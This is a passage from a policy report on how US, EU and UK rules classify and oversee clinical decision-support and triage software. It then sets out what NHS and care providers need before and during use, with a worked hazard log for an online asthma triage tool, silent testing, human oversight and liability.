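The first two changes matter most. According to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, software that gives a single recommendation can now count as "non-device". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, read the change more narrowly: the software is still legally a device, but the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules. The wording of the guidance supports their reading. The distinction has little effect on developers today, but it means the FDA could start enforcing the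 rules without asking Congress.

In the FDA's examples, whether software is regulated depends on how urgent the patient's situation is. The FDA will not regulate software that uses weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test to predict a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events, but it will if the software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a set of slides from an FDA briefing, makes the same distinction for back pain. Software that recommends physiotherapy or a surgeon is not regulated if it is for patients with chronic pain, but it is regulated if it is for patients who have just been injured and may need immediate treatment.

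Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA gives no cut-off for software that predicts events between 24 hours and several years ahead. Its list of devices includes software that uses daily measurements to predict hospital admission for heart failure, but does not state how far ahead the software predicts. A developer whose tool predicts events over the next week, as Cera's 2024 falls model did, could not tell from these examples whether the tool counted as a device.

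Under the timing rule, the FDA can also treat closely related functions differently. Its examples of products it will not regulate include software that suggests a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on symptoms and earlier treatment. But software that warns a nurse of sepsis, for which the patient may need the same antibiotic within the hour, needs the agency's authorisation.

### Whether professionals can check the advice

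The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth criterion by telling professionals who the software is for and what information it needs. Makers should also describe in plain language how the software works, what data they used to develop it and how well it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag any missing information.

A large training set doesn't exempt software from being classed as a device. In one of the FDA's examples, a company uses 100,000 cases from ten sites to develop software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The advice isn't urgent, and the company publishes a summary of the software's performance. The FDA still classes the software as a device because doctors can't see which facts it used, what most influenced its recommendation, or whether the company tested it on separate data from a suitable range of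 patients.

The FDA recommends that makers describe their validation results, but it sets no minimum sensitivity or standard of calibration. If a tool qualifies for the exemption, the agency also does not check those results before sale. A hospital could therefore receive a clear, honest account of a mediocre tool, and that account is useful only if someone there can interpret it.

The FDA is concerned about automation bias, which it divides into following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. It reasons that both errors are more likely in an emergency, when the user has no time to consider other information. Cooley objects that the agency supports this with a single article from 2004, published by an aerospace institute before smartphones were common.

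The objection to the citation is fair, but the 2025 Jabbour trial and the Lahore trial of flawed advice both support the basic concern. Neither trial varied how much time clinicians had, so they don't show that urgency makes the problem worse. The FDA's view that it does is plausible but needs better evidence than the agency cites.

Explanations did little to protect clinicians from wrong advice in either the 2023 Jabbour experiment or the Spitzer study. These results call into question the exemption's assumption that a professional who can see the basis for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. Letting professionals check advice is still worthwhile, but regulators shouldn't count on it to catch most errors.

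### Tools for patients

Software that gives recommendations to patients or carers does not qualify for the exemption, because the third criterion requires the software to support a health professional. The FDA regards such software as a device, but under separate policies it does not enforce the rules for some patient apps that it considers low risk.

Those policies leave it unclear how chatbots will be regulated. The law firm Covington notes that the January guidance contains nothing new on symptom checkers or health chatbots. Drafts issued before 2022 would have left some patient tools unregulated, but the FDA dropped that proposal from the final version. The agency planned to revise its policy on mobile medical apps in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026.

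A product's legal status also depends on what its maker intends it to do. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. That disclaimer may affect the product's legal status, but it doesn't make a wrong answer any safer.

The FDA revised its guidance on general wellness products on the same day. Gonzalez and Newberger explain that under this guidance, a wearable sold for wellness may suggest that a user see a professional but may not describe the reading as abnormal. They expect this to confuse people. A user who gets such a message can't tell whether the device has detected something worrying or the message is only a precaution.

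### The case for loosening the rules, and the case against

FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said the January changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Critics of the 2022 guidance had argued that some of its conditions went beyond what Congress wrote. The clearest problem was the demand for a list of treatment options. If a patient had only one reasonable option, a developer had to add worse alternatives or go through device regulation, which Covington says made it hard to follow good clinical practice.

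A tool that lists several possible diagnoses may not be safer than one that gives a single diagnosis. In the Spitzer study, radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses did little better than those without AI, so the study doesn't support making a tool show several options when one is enough.

The case against deregulation is strongest for risk scores. Gonzalez and Newberger ask whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, and warn that unvalidated scores could harm patients. They advise device companies and think the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, so they are not opposed to deregulation in general. They add that the agency did not ask for public comments first, which is unusual for changes of this size.

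Hundreds of hospitals were using the original Epic sepsis model before researchers at Michigan found it much less accurate than the company had reported, which shows why outside checks matter. Sepsis alerts are still regulated under the new policy, but a ten-year risk score could have a similar gap between claimed and actual accuracy. Doctors would have more time to question such a score, but its errors would also take years to show.

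According to the National Law Review, the FDA does not explain how it will decide, under its single-recommendation policy, that only one option is clinically appropriate. In practice the developer makes that judgement first, and the FDA may never review it.

Covington also notes that officials presented the guidance as being about AI, but it does not directly address how AI products could meet the criteria and leaves open how the FDA will regulate chatbots for clinicians. A language model is hard to assign to either category in advance because it can produce a list for one patient, a single answer for the next and an urgent warning for a third.

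Allowing single recommendations was sensible because little evidence supported requiring a list. Relaxing the rules for risk scores is harder to defend without some independent check of the scores' accuracy.

### Device classes in the European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the class of decision-support software depends mainly on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally Class IIa. It is Class IIb if such a decision could seriously worsen someone's health or lead to surgery, and Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Most other medical software is Class I.

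A missed case of sepsis can kill, which points to Class III. But EU guidance also considers how strongly the software's output determines what happens next, so an alert that a nurse and doctor must confirm could be Class IIb. A notified body has to assess the tool in either case.

According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, makers selling in the EU can certify a device themselves only if it is in Class I and is neither sterile nor used for measuring. All other devices need a notified body, an outside assessor. Software that influences diagnosis or treatment probably rarely qualifies for self-certification. A US developer whose heart-risk score needs no FDA review would probably have to pay for an outside assessment before selling it in Germany.

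### High-risk AI under the AI Act

The AI Act adds a second classification. A tool can be "high-risk" either because of its device class or because of what it does.

The first route covers AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that needs assessment by a notified body. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025) lists Classes IIa, IIb and III as high-risk and simple Class I devices as not high-risk. The device class is therefore decided first. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reports that being high-risk under the AI Act does not move a product into a higher device class.

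The second route is a list of sensitive uses, which includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The tool used in Yale's emergency departments would clearly be covered if an EU hospital adopted it. A sepsis alert on a ward probably would not be, because the patient has already been admitted, though it probably would be if an emergency department used it at the front desk to decide whom a doctor sees first. English tools such as Patchs and Smart Triage sort requests to general practices, so it is less certain whether "emergency" would cover them.

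The second route matters most for software that hospitals build themselves. MDCG's list excludes devices that a hospital makes and uses in-house from the first route. A university hospital's own sepsis model could therefore fall outside the AI Act's high-risk duties when used on the ward but come under them if staff used it for emergency triage.

A company selling a high-risk sepsis tool will have to:

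- manage its risks throughout its life, including risks to people's fundamental rights
- develop and test it on data that suit the patients it is for
- keep technical records and make the software log its own operation
- tell hospitals how accurate it is and when it is likely to fail
- design it so that staff can understand, question and override it

Hospitals must also follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the tool, monitor how it performs and keep its logs. For the listed uses, they generally have to tell patients that they are using the tool, and public bodies must assess its effect on people's rights before first using it.

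The AI Act explicitly requires that the people overseeing a tool be able to keep automation bias in mind. The FDA considers automation bias when deciding whether to regulate a product at all. The European approach covers more of a tool's everyday use, but it relies on reminding people about the bias, and doctors in the Lahore trial did worse with flawed advice despite their AI training.

The AI Act's more substantial addition is its coverage of risks to fundamental rights. A device assessment concentrates on whether a product is safe and performs as intended. A triage model trained on past admissions could meet that standard on average and still underestimate how urgently some groups of patients need care. The AI Act gives the maker a separate legal reason to check for this.

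### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. On a plain reading, the duties will apply to the emergency department version of the sepsis tool from 2 December 2027 and to the ward version from 2 August 2028.

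Makers had complained that medical device law and the AI Act would both regulate the same product. RAPS reported that the then-pending amendment would keep medical devices under the AI Act but let the European Commission exempt them from some high-risk requirements. There is a good argument for the exemptions, because device law already requires makers to manage risks before and after sale, and a second set of documents about the same risks would help nobody.

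The delay matters more for triage software that no notified body examines than for a commercial sepsis tool, which a notified body must assess anyway. A hospital's own triage model, for example, will not have to meet the AI Act's requirements on logging, accuracy or oversight until December 2027. Tools already on sale when the requirements take effect may be exempt for longer, because the Act generally covers them only once their makers change the design significantly.

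### Self-declared devices in Great Britain

Great Britain uses the same four class names as the EU, but its regulations date from 2002 and follow an older European law with a weaker rule for software. The maker of a Class I device decides that it meets the requirements, declares this and registers the device with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Registration does not mean that the MHRA has examined the evidence. An approved body must assess devices in Classes IIa, IIb and III.

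Under the older rule, software moves above Class I mainly if it allows direct diagnosis or monitors vital functions. A tool that shows a nurse the message "this patient probably has sepsis" comes close to making a diagnosis, so it should be at least Class IIa. If the company changed the message to "consider reviewing this patient" and described the product as a way of organising the record, it might declare the tool Class I, although the calculation and the danger of a missed case would be unchanged. The MHRA could challenge the declaration only if it noticed it.

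New functions and real-world use can also change a tool's classification. MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes a workshop that examined how this happens. AI Airlock, the agency's programme for trying out regulation on real products, included TORTUS, a language-model tool for clinical consultations that its maker has declared to be Class I. If a tool of this kind began by summarising consultations and later suggested diagnoses, the original declaration would no longer fit.

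ABHI, which represents health technology companies, told the MHRA that enforcement for self-declared devices had been "especially low-visibility". It pointed out that software does harm indirectly, through misleading outputs or too much trust in them, so regulators need performance data rather than waiting for an obvious failure. If software wrongly rates a patient as routine, the error may look like an ordinary late diagnosis, which makes it harder to identify than a broken infusion pump.

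The MHRA published draft rules for devices entering the market in 2026, the biggest update to the 2002 regulations since Brexit. HSJ (2026), a health service news outlet, reported in May that regulatory leaders were worried about how the draft classified software. The draft might put a chatbot for treating severe mental illness in the same category as a walking stick and let its maker certify it.

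### The National Commission's recommendations

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on replacing this system. Its chair, Alastair Denniston, also worked on the randomised trial of AI Consult in Kenya. The commission published its report on 10 September 2026 after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. Its central conclusion was that regulation should be more proportionate, cover a product's whole life and involve the whole health system (MHRA, *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you*, 2026).

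HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission found many AI products are self-declared as Class I, which leaves their risks and benefits poorly understood. Some of these products may need more than registration before use. The commission wants a clearer definition of a medical device and a classification system that better reflects clinical risk, with lighter requirements for products that really are low risk.

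MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the proposed staged authorisation of new AI models to L-plates for learner drivers. A sepsis tool might start in a few hospitals that could supervise it closely, and its maker would have to show that it worked there before getting fuller authorisation. If Epic's original model had gone through a similar process, a hospital might have found its low sensitivity before hundreds of others adopted it.

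Under this approach, the first hospitals would be those best prepared to use AI, and a tool may do worse in a hospital with fewer staff or less training. The warnings at Penda made little difference until Penda coached its clinicians, and the accuracy of Epic's revised model varied even among health systems that had all tuned it. The first stage should therefore include some ordinary hospitals, with extra support to keep their patients safe.

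The commission also wants continuous monitoring in place of a single approval. Makers would report on performance more regularly and have a process for reporting declines. The MHRA would provide clearer ways to approve planned changes in advance, because the present rules make it difficult to keep an AI model up to date. Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI in NHS hospitals, says performance can change once a system is in routine use. He has a commercial interest in monitoring, but Epic's results varied between hospitals, which is consistent with his view.

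Monitoring a tool in live use is hard because a warning that prevents harm may count as a false alarm, as with Cera's falls tool. Someone has to review a sample of cases, including patients the tool did not flag, and hospitals need the staff to do it.

The public would be able to search for safety information about a particular device, including reports of adverse incidents. The usefulness of such a register depends on people reporting incidents, and a national investigation had already found under-reporting with GPs' online consultation tools. A device with no recorded incidents might be safe, or its users might not be reporting them. The commission recommends improving the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and staff report problems with medicines and devices.

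The MHRA would also get stronger powers to act against makers that break the law, including fines. Fines could make a false Class I declaration expensive if the agency has enough staff to detect it.

HTN reports that the commission wants providers, professionals and regulators to have distinct duties alongside the maker's, and contracts to record which risk controls the maker and the buyer have each agreed to. For the sepsis tool, a contract could make the company responsible for reporting a drop in sensitivity and the hospital responsible for making sure someone answers each alert. The commission hopes these measures will keep frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight" of safety after a tool is introduced. It also recommends a toolkit to help providers judge whether they are ready, and wants patients to have access to redress when care falls below a reasonable standard.

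Clearer contracts would help, but a small practice or care company has little power to negotiate with a large supplier. Standard contract terms for the whole NHS would probably protect small providers better than a general duty to agree terms. The next section covers the clinical safety standards that providers in England already have to follow.

Public support for AI in health care seems to depend on safeguards like these. The 78 people in the Health Foundation's workshops put accuracy first and saw human oversight as essential. In the commission's call for evidence, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current rules ensure safety and performance. People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so that figure doesn't represent the public or the health service as a whole.

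The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October and set out first steps for each, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). On the same day, the MHRA opened applications for a new phase of AI Airlock on monitoring devices after sale, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Accepting the recommendations does not change the law, so until new regulations take effect, a company can still declare a tool Class I, and the hospital or practice that buys it may be the first organisation outside the company to examine the evidence.

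## What health and care providers should require before and during use

In England, a practice, hospital or care company that adopts a triage tool has to assess its safety locally, whether or not a device regulator has checked it. Two NHS standards describe how to do this, and a procurement form and inspections add more checks. None of these sets a minimum accuracy, so providers have to ask for evidence of accuracy themselves.

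### The clinical safety standards

DCB0129 applies to the makers of health IT, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that put it into use, including social care providers. The current versions, 4.2 and 3.2, both date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

Makers and providers each appoint a clinical safety officer and keep a hazard log, which lists each way the system could harm someone, the controls against it and the remaining risk. Each also writes a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The maker's safety case covers the product itself, while the provider's covers its use in a particular place, including who reads requests at lunchtime and what happens when that person is off sick.

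A provider's safety officer must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration and training in digital safety, according to CQC's *GP mythbuster 109*. At the mental health trust for Birmingham and Solihull (BSMHFT), the officer advises whether a system is safe to use, but the director of nursing authorises it, according to the trust's *Clinical Safety of Health IT Systems Policy* (2020). The director can authorise a product whose maker doesn't comply with DCB0129, but the trust may then have to write the missing safety documents itself.

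Official sources disagree about the standards' legal force. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells adopters that compliance is "legally required". NHS England says organisations must "have regard to" the current versions, which in practice means taking them seriously and having a good reason for any departure. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to bind both care organisations and IT suppliers. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* gives 11 September 2026 as the closing date for a consultation on revising the standards.

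The revision is overdue, as NHS England accepts that the 2018 versions do not adequately cover the risks of AI. Its 11 focus groups also wanted stronger monitoring after launch and found the current means of enforcing compliance insufficient. BSMHFT's policy acknowledged that many of the trust's own systems would not comply when the policy took effect, and allowed a year to fix this. A buyer should therefore ask to see the hazard log and safety case, not just a statement that the product complies.

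### The procurement form and the inspector

The Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) are a standard set of questions that suppliers answer for buyers in the NHS and adult social care. They cover clinical safety, data protection, technical security, usability and accessibility, and whether the product works with other systems. NHS England's *How Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) works* explains that the current form dates from 24 February 2026 and that suppliers must keep it up to date for each version of their product. The current form has a quarter fewer questions than the old one.

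Buyers should not write their own versions of the DTAC form, but they can ask for information it doesn't cover. They should ask how often the tool misses emergencies, because a secure, accessible product with complete paperwork could still miss many of them. Software that a hospital builds for itself has to meet the same standards, though NHS England's *Conduct a DTAC assessment* does not require a separate assessment if the hospital checked the software against them during development.

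In general practices, inspectors from the Care Quality Commission (CQC) look for a hazard log, a trained safety officer, a way to report errors, and a non-digital route to care. They also expect audits or similar records showing that people oversee the tool's output. The CQC's guidance covers other digital tools as well as AI, so it also applies to triage software that only follows fixed rules.

If a practice chooses a product from an NHS procurement list, CQC considers it reasonable to assume that the maker has met the developer standards. This saves each practice from repeating the same paperwork, but the list can't show how well a tool works for a particular practice's patients.

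### What the American guidance adds

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, incident reporting, bias and training. The Joint Commission accredits US hospitals, and CHAI develops guidance with health systems, technology companies and patient groups.

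| | English standards and CQC guidance | Joint Commission and CHAI |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Providers must have regard to the standards | Voluntary |
| Who leads | A senior registered clinician | Someone with technology expertise, ideally in AI |
| Main record | Hazard log and safety case | AI policies, with regular reports to the board |
| Accuracy | No specific test of local accuracy | Ask whether the supplier will tune or test the tool on a representative local sample |
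| Bias | Seek assurance from the supplier | Check before launch and during use, for the populations served |
| Incidents | Report to the supplier and national systems | Also share anonymised reports through an independent body |

The American guidance covers accuracy better, while the English system is better at making a named clinician think through how a particular patient could be harmed. A provider can use both by adding the American questions about local testing to an English hazard log.

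The Joint Commission also runs a voluntary AI certification. Hackensack Meridian Health, New Jersey's largest health network, reports that it was the first to earn it (*HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI*, 2026). The certificate covers an organisation's processes, not its products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. A certified hospital could therefore still be using an inaccurate tool.

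### One hazard worked through

Suppose a general practice uses an online tool that can advise patients before staff have read their requests. At 7:30 on a Friday evening, a woman with asthma writes that she is wheezing and has used her blue inhaler far more than usual since the morning. The tool rates the request as routine and offers her an appointment on Tuesday.

The hazard log would call this "tool tells a person with worsening asthma to wait". It could happen for several reasons:

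- The form doesn't ask how often she has used the inhaler or whether it still helps.
- She misunderstands a question.
- The tool gives too much weight to a reassuring detail, as ChatGPT Health did when a man with asthma could speak in full sentences.
- The advice was reasonable when she got it, but she became worse afterwards.
- The tool flags the request, but nobody reads it until Monday.

A misunderstood question during an emergency call played a part in the death of 22-year-old Roman Barr in December 2023, according to the coroner's findings, reproduced by Patient Safety Learning. His father did not understand the scripted question, which asked whether Roman was "a deathly colour", and explained that his son was of mixed ethnicity and had darker skin. Roman's lips were bluish, but nobody asked whether they were blue or grey. Hospital delays had left no ambulances free, so his family drove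 him to hospital, and he had a cardiac arrest on the way.

The coroner found that clearer wording would probably have put Roman in the most urgent category, with an ambulance expected within about ten minutes, and that an earlier ambulance would probably have saved him. The people responsible for the script had rejected a recommendation to change the question. The script was not AI, but an online form or a chatbot can include an equally unclear question.

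To score the hazard, the practice could use the scale in NHS Digital and PRSB's *Clinical Safety Case Report* (2018), which concerned a standard for children's health records. It combines severity and likelihood into a risk score from 1 to 5. These are the scores for hazards that could kill:

| Likelihood | One death ("major") | Several deaths ("catastrophic") |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 5 | 5 |
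| High | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 2 | 3 |

The practice should start with a severity of "catastrophic", because a faulty rule gives the same advice to everyone who enters the same answers until somebody notices, whereas a tired receptionist may misjudge one caller. The likelihood is "medium", which the scale defines as "possible", so the hazard scores 4 and the practice must remove it or add controls.

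| Where | Control |
|---|---|
| Display | Ask in plain words how often the person has used the inhaler today, whether it helped, and whether their lips or tongue look blue or grey |
| Display | Never show "routine", "low risk" or a green label for a breathing problem |
| Display | Put this above everything else: "Call 999 now if your inhaler isn't helping, you are too breathless to speak in full sentences, or your lips or tongue look blue or grey. If you are getting worse in any other way, call 111 now. Don't wait for our reply." |
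| Workflow | Stop automatic booking if the request mentions asthma, wheezing, an inhaler or breathlessness, and alert a named clinician, who phones the patient |
| Workflow | Pass the alert to a second person if nobody opens it within 15 minutes |
| Workflow | When the practice is closed, send people with breathing problems to 111 or 999 and don't accept the request |
| Workflow | Check every asthma request from the previous day for advice that was not urgent enough |

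The times and wording are examples for the practice's clinicians to approve. Several of the controls follow NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Digital total triage* (2021), a summary of hazards for practices that use online requests. It recommends telling patients what to do if they get worse or receive no reply, and having staff screen requests even when the software flags urgent ones. It rates a shortage of staff to respond as an extreme risk, so the practice needs enough clinicians on duty for the alerts to work.

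These controls should reveal a fault after it affects one patient rather than several, which lowers the severity to "major". The likelihood should fall to "low", giving a score of 3. Under the report's rules, that score is acceptable only if reducing the risk further is impractical.

For two of the hazards they left at a risk rating of 3, NHS Digital and PRSB said that the severity couldn't change and the likelihood was already as low as possible. Almost any hazard log could include that sentence. It would be better for the practice to name the next control it considered and explain why it rejected that control. For example, a practice might decide against phoning every patient with asthma who sends any request because this could delay calls to sicker people.

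The score is also too coarse to show whether the controls work. "Low" means that harm "could occur but in the great majority of occasions will not", which fits both 1 case in 20 and 1 in 20,000, so the log should include counts. If a test found no under-triage in 140 asthma requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%.

The safety officer then recommends whether to go ahead. Because the partners who run the practice control its staffing and budget, they accept the remaining risk in writing, and the supplier can't accept it for them.

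The practice should also decide in advance what would make it stop using the tool. If the tool tells someone who needs emergency care to wait, and no safeguard catches the mistake, the practice should switch off automatic advice for breathing problems the same day, even if the patient recovers. It should do the same if two alerts go unopened in a week, or if the supplier changes the questions or the model without warning. The duty doctor needs the authority to switch the advice off without calling a meeting, and the safety officer should review the evidence before anyone switches it back on.

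### Requirements in order of use

The same approach works for other hazards and tools. The table lists what providers should require, roughly in the order they will need it.

| Requirement | Reason | Evidence from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | A tool that works for adults may be unsafe for children | A statement of who it is for, where, and whom it excludes, matching its device registration |
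| Local accuracy by patient group | A good average can hide failures in one group | Counts of missed and correctly flagged cases by age, sex, ethnicity, language and disability |
| Silent testing | It reveals errors before anyone acts on them | Every output from the test, plus results from earlier sites |
| A threshold that clinicians approve | The right balance depends on the harm of each error and on local staffing | Missed cases and alerts per day at several thresholds |
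| Wording of risk levels and confidence | "Low risk" can sound like permission to wait | Tests of what patients and staff do after reading it, and calibration results for any percentage |
| Safety-netting | Every tool misses some people | The exact advice, in each language, and a test of whether people understand it |
| A route to a human | Some people can't use the form, or get worse after sending it | A demonstration, and figures on how many people give up partway |
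| Staff training | Staff need to know what the tool tends to miss | Real examples of its mistakes |
| Version control | An update can change the advice | A log of changes, and results for the same test cases on each version |
| Follow-up of people labelled low risk | Missed cases are in this group | A list of everyone the tool assessed, with the label each person got |
| Incident reporting | Other sites may have the same fault | Past incidents and what the supplier did about them |
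| Contract terms | The provider may have to pay for a fault in the product | Proof of insurance, and agreement to audits and notice of changes |
| The right to withdraw | A provider that can't afford to stop may keep using an unsafe tool | A tested off switch, return of records, and no penalty for stopping on safety grounds |

Safety-netting, a way to reach a human and the right to withdraw all depend on the provider as well as the supplier. A practice that has cut its phone staff to pay for a tool can't easily switch the tool off, even if the contract allows it.

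### Silent testing and new versions

A single practice usually sees too few emergencies to measure a tool's accuracy well. In the opening section's example, 1,000 callers include 20 emergencies, and the tool flags 18 of them. That is a sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 97%. If five of the 20 emergencies involve people who speak little English, five cases are too few to tell whether the tool is less accurate for them. Practices that use the same version of a tool should pool their results and also check for any site with much worse results than the rest.

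Silent testing can't show whether patients would understand the tool's advice or whether staff would respond to its alerts, because neither group sees them. It also creates a duty to act on what the tool finds. In Nairobi, AI Consult logged correct warnings about a patient who died, but the clinician could not see them. A clinician outside the treating team should check the most urgent hidden alerts each day and step in when necessary, even though this slightly weakens the comparison.

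Testing has to continue after launch because patients, records and software change. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, recommends monitoring for a gradual loss of accuracy, with set thresholds for concern and a process for escalating problems. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest checking tools more often the closer they are to decisions about patients, and agreeing with the supplier on who does the monitoring.

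Updates are harder to track if a triage company builds its product on another company's language model. BSMHFT's policy warned in 2020 that the original suppliers of third-party components have probably not assessed them for use in health care, and that updates to these components can create new risks. The contract should therefore require the triage company to give notice of changes to the underlying model as well as to the product. Before accepting an update, the provider can run a fixed set of cases, including the woman with asthma, through both versions and check whether the new one rates any of them as less urgent.

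### Why following up only flagged patients hides missed cases

Suppose an advice line with the same 1,000 callers follows up only the people its tool flags. At the looser threshold in the opening section, the tool finds 18 emergencies among 165 flagged callers. At the stricter one, it finds 15 among 64. The stricter threshold misses five emergencies instead of two, but the follow-up includes none of the missed callers. It shows only that the share of correct flags has risen from 11% to 23%, so the tool seems to have improved.

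Checking a small random sample of low-risk callers probably won't reveal the problem either. With two missed emergencies among 835 low-risk callers, a sample of 100 has about a 23% chance of including at least one of them.

A better method is to take everyone the tool labelled low risk and search their records for an ambulance call, A&E visit, emergency admission or death in the following week. A clinician then reads the records of those who had one and judges whether the original request contained signs of danger, preferably without seeing the tool's label. Many of these events will be unrelated to the request. For example, a person who asked about a rash may break an ankle two days later. The provider should also phone a sample of the people labelled low risk, because records miss those who got worse at home and told nobody.

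Incident reports can't replace this search. CQC expects practices to report problems to the software developer and through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, and to share lessons through a national patient safety service when patients are at risk. But staff can report a missed emergency only if they find out about it, and the hospital that treats the patient may not know that a tool had advised waiting.

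### The time and authority that human oversight needs

If a practice receives 100 online requests a day, spending two minutes on each takes three hours and 20 minutes of clinical time. If the practice allows only half an hour, the reviewer has 18 seconds per request, enough to read the tool's summary but probably not the patient's own words or medical record. The practice should include the reviewer's hours in the cost of the tool.

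Reviewers also need information the tool didn't use, as Allegheny's call screeners had. For the woman with asthma, a phone call that lets the clinician hear her breathing is a much better check than rereading the form.

Staff also need to be free to disagree with the tool. If they have to give a reason only when they override a recommendation, following it becomes the easier choice. NHS Resolution advises recording the reasons for both following and overriding AI recommendations, which avoids this problem if the form is short. Managers should also be careful about ranking staff by how often they follow warnings. Penda's rankings were part of a campaign that got clinicians to act on more warnings, but such rankings can also discourage justified overrides.

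An audit can show whether reviewers are checking the tool's ratings. If they changed none of the last 500, either the tool is extremely accurate or they are approving its ratings without checking them. A practice can find out which by adding a few invented patients with deliberately wrong ratings. NHS England and NHS Improvement already recommend using test patients to check an online system from end to end.

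### Who is liable

If the woman with asthma came to harm, she would probably sue the practice. NHS Resolution considers claims "far more likely" against the NHS organisation that treated the patient than against the AI developer. Its schemes cover negligence in NHS care that involves AI, even when staff use a tool without approval, but they don't pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence.

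English courts generally judge a clinician by whether a responsible body of professionals would have acted the same way, and whether there is a logical basis for doing so. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's account of a statement by legal experts, concludes that this test still applies when clinicians use AI. It adds that an NHS trust's duty of care to its patients is non-delegable, so a trust can't escape it by handing the task to a supplier.

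Courts have not yet settled how these rules apply to AI. If a clinician read the asthma request and agreed with the tool's advice, the dispute would be about that clinician's judgement. If nobody read it, the court would probably look at whether the practice acted reasonably in letting the tool advise patients on its own. A hazard log that identified the danger but contained no working controls would then count against the practice, though leaving out such a foreseeable danger would look worse.

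The maker could also be liable for a defective product, but this is uncertain. New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* reports a warning from the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors, that clinicians could bear all the legal responsibility because the law does not clearly define AI systems as products. The society has an interest in limiting its members' liability, but the concern is fair because doctors can't inspect the code or fix its faults.

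The contract can shift some of the cost of a claim back to the tool's maker. NHS Resolution says it should require the maker to have enough indemnity cover and set out how the provider would recover money after a claim. Providers should also record which version of each tool was in use at any time. Without this record, a practice might be unable to show what a patient saw on a particular day.

### What small providers can realistically do

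DCB0160 also covers social care, but a home-care company with 40 clients may not employ any registered clinicians, in which case it can't appoint a safety officer from its own staff. CQC suggests that general practices without the expertise ask their commissioner, their local network of practices or an outside firm for help. A care company could likewise ask the council or NHS body that pays for its clients' care.

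When many providers use the same product, commissioners should do much of the safety work. NHS England and NHS Improvement took this view in 2021 about triage tools that NHS commissioners bought for general practices. If the same principle applied to home care, 100 small companies using the same falls software would not each have to write a hazard log based on little more than the supplier's version.

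A small company also can't realistically test a tool's accuracy by itself. If 3% of clients fall each week, as in the falls example, a company with 40 clients will record about one fall a week and need four months to reach 20. It should ask for pooled results from similar companies, preferably checked by someone independent of the supplier.

The company knows its own staff and clients best, so its manager can go through the supplier's hazard log and mark every control that depends on something the company doesn't have, such as a nurse on call or a branch office open on Sundays. If the supplier can't offer a workable alternative to a marked control, the company should leave the function that relies on it switched off.

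A small provider without clinical support should use a tool only to prompt extra checks that do little harm if the tool is wrong, such as making sure a walking frame is within reach. It should not use the tool to tell clients that symptoms can wait, or to shorten visits for clients labelled low-risk. Someone needs to read even simple prompts every day, and a provider that can't arrange this should not buy the tool.
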